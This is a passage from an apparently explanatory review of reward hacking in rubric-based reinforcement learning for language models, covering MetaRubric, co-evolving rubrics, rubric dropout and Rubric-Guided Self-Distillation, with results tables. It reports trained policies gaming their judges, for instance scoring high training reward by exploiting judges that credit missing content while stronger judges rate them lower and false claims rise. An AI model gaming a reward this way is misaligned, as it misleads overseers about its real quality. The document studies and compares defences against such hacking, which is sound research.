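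Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training scores didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect this is partly because policies learned the training judge's preferences. Changing the criteria doesn't remove that problem if the same judge applies them all.

Other teams have changed when and how the rubric updates. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains both the policy and the model that writes the rubrics within each step. It argues that a rubric most answers already satisfy invites superficial shortcuts. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, instead wait until rewards stay saturated before retraining the rubric writer. Their method beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks. This is good evidence for updating rubrics when they stop separating answers, but it doesn't show that doing so reduces hacking.

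### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focused on judges that give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. A criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

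To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers from training that the judge had credited. GPT-5.5 removed the content needed for one criterion from each answer but left the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and left the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content changed the verdicts much less often than it should have.

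They also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave the policy lower scores on held-out prompts.

In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three scores. If the judge gives 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for presence and 0.8 for support, the credit is 0.1. The reward also falls when an answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. A separate small model tries to answer factual questions from the policy's text alone, and its results add to the reward. Between stages of training, the system reweights the criteria and clarifies the vague ones.

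Compared with ordinary rubric training, this method improved HealthBench-Hard scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points and PubMedQA accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points. But it changes the judging, prompts, weights and wording together, so the total gain doesn't isolate the effect of preventing false credit.

### Training without a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, removed the judge from training. Their method, RGSD, relies on the same effect as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap: a model scores much better on a rubric that it can read. The policy writes an answer from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the prompt, the rubric and the policy's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training minimises

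average over tokens of D(policy's probabilities without the rubric, frozen model's probabilities with it),

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. No judge gives a score, so the policy has no score to exploit.

The team compared RGSD with GRPO on four Qwen models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge and GPT-5.4 for evaluation. At each run's best checkpoint, RGSD improved medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. RGSD therefore did about as well on the rubrics while avoiding roughly 1 million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science.

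The answers differed more than the scores did. GPT-5.4 extracted the factual claims from the Qwen2.5-7B policies' answers to 300 HealthBench prompts and checked them using only its own knowledge.

| Policy | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |
| After RGSD | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |

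This result is worse for GRPO than Mahmoud and colleagues' earlier count, in which answers that met more presence criteria did not have a higher proportion of incorrect claims. RGSD avoided much, but not all, of the increase in false claims. Some of the remaining increase could come from the rubrics, since they reward a small model for stating more facts than it can reliably get right.

RGSD's advantage may instead come from limiting optimisation. It trains the policy to match a frozen model's behaviour, so the policy can't keep pushing a score upwards. This also limits how much the policy can improve. On the medical rubrics, RGSD closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original model's scores with and without the rubric in view, and in science about a ninth.

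Using a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, changed the comparison. GRPO nearly matched RGSD on the medical rubrics (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it on the science rubrics (39.2 against 35.9). By the end of medical training, though, GRPO's answers were about 1,200 tokens long, compared with 700 for RGSD. None of these tests used rubric-free judges to compare whole answers, so they can't show which policy people would prefer.

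### What each repair changed

The table gives the main result for each repair and shows whether the researchers measured hacking itself or only final performance.

| Repair | Presumed cause | Main result | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% dropout (8B) | Fixed criteria keep rewarding the same shortcut | Late gold score rose from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science | Hacking: training and gold scores every 20 steps |
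| Block dropout (8B) | Overlapping criteria preserve the shortcut's reward | A further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science | Hacking, by the same method |
| POW3R | Fixed weights ignore what the policy can currently learn | Faster learning, but a late gold score 1.2 points below ordinary GRPO's | Rubric performance originally; hacking in the *Rubric Dropout* comparison |
| RubricArmor | Criteria are missing or vague | Preference accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%; best in 13 of 15 training comparisons | Final performance |
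| Online Rubrics Elicitation | The rubric misses behaviour that emerges in training | Length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.0 to as much as 31.5 | Performance on held-out tests |
| DR Tulu's changing rubrics | Fixed criteria miss new facts and tricks | Up to 2 points over fixed search-based rubrics | Benchmark performance |
| MetaRubric | The judge credits missing content | 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard | Hacking under ordinary rewards; final performance for the repair |
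| RGSD | The policy exploits the judge's score | Rubric scores similar to GRPO's; 35.1% of claims false, against 45.1% | Stronger judge's scores and false claims during training |
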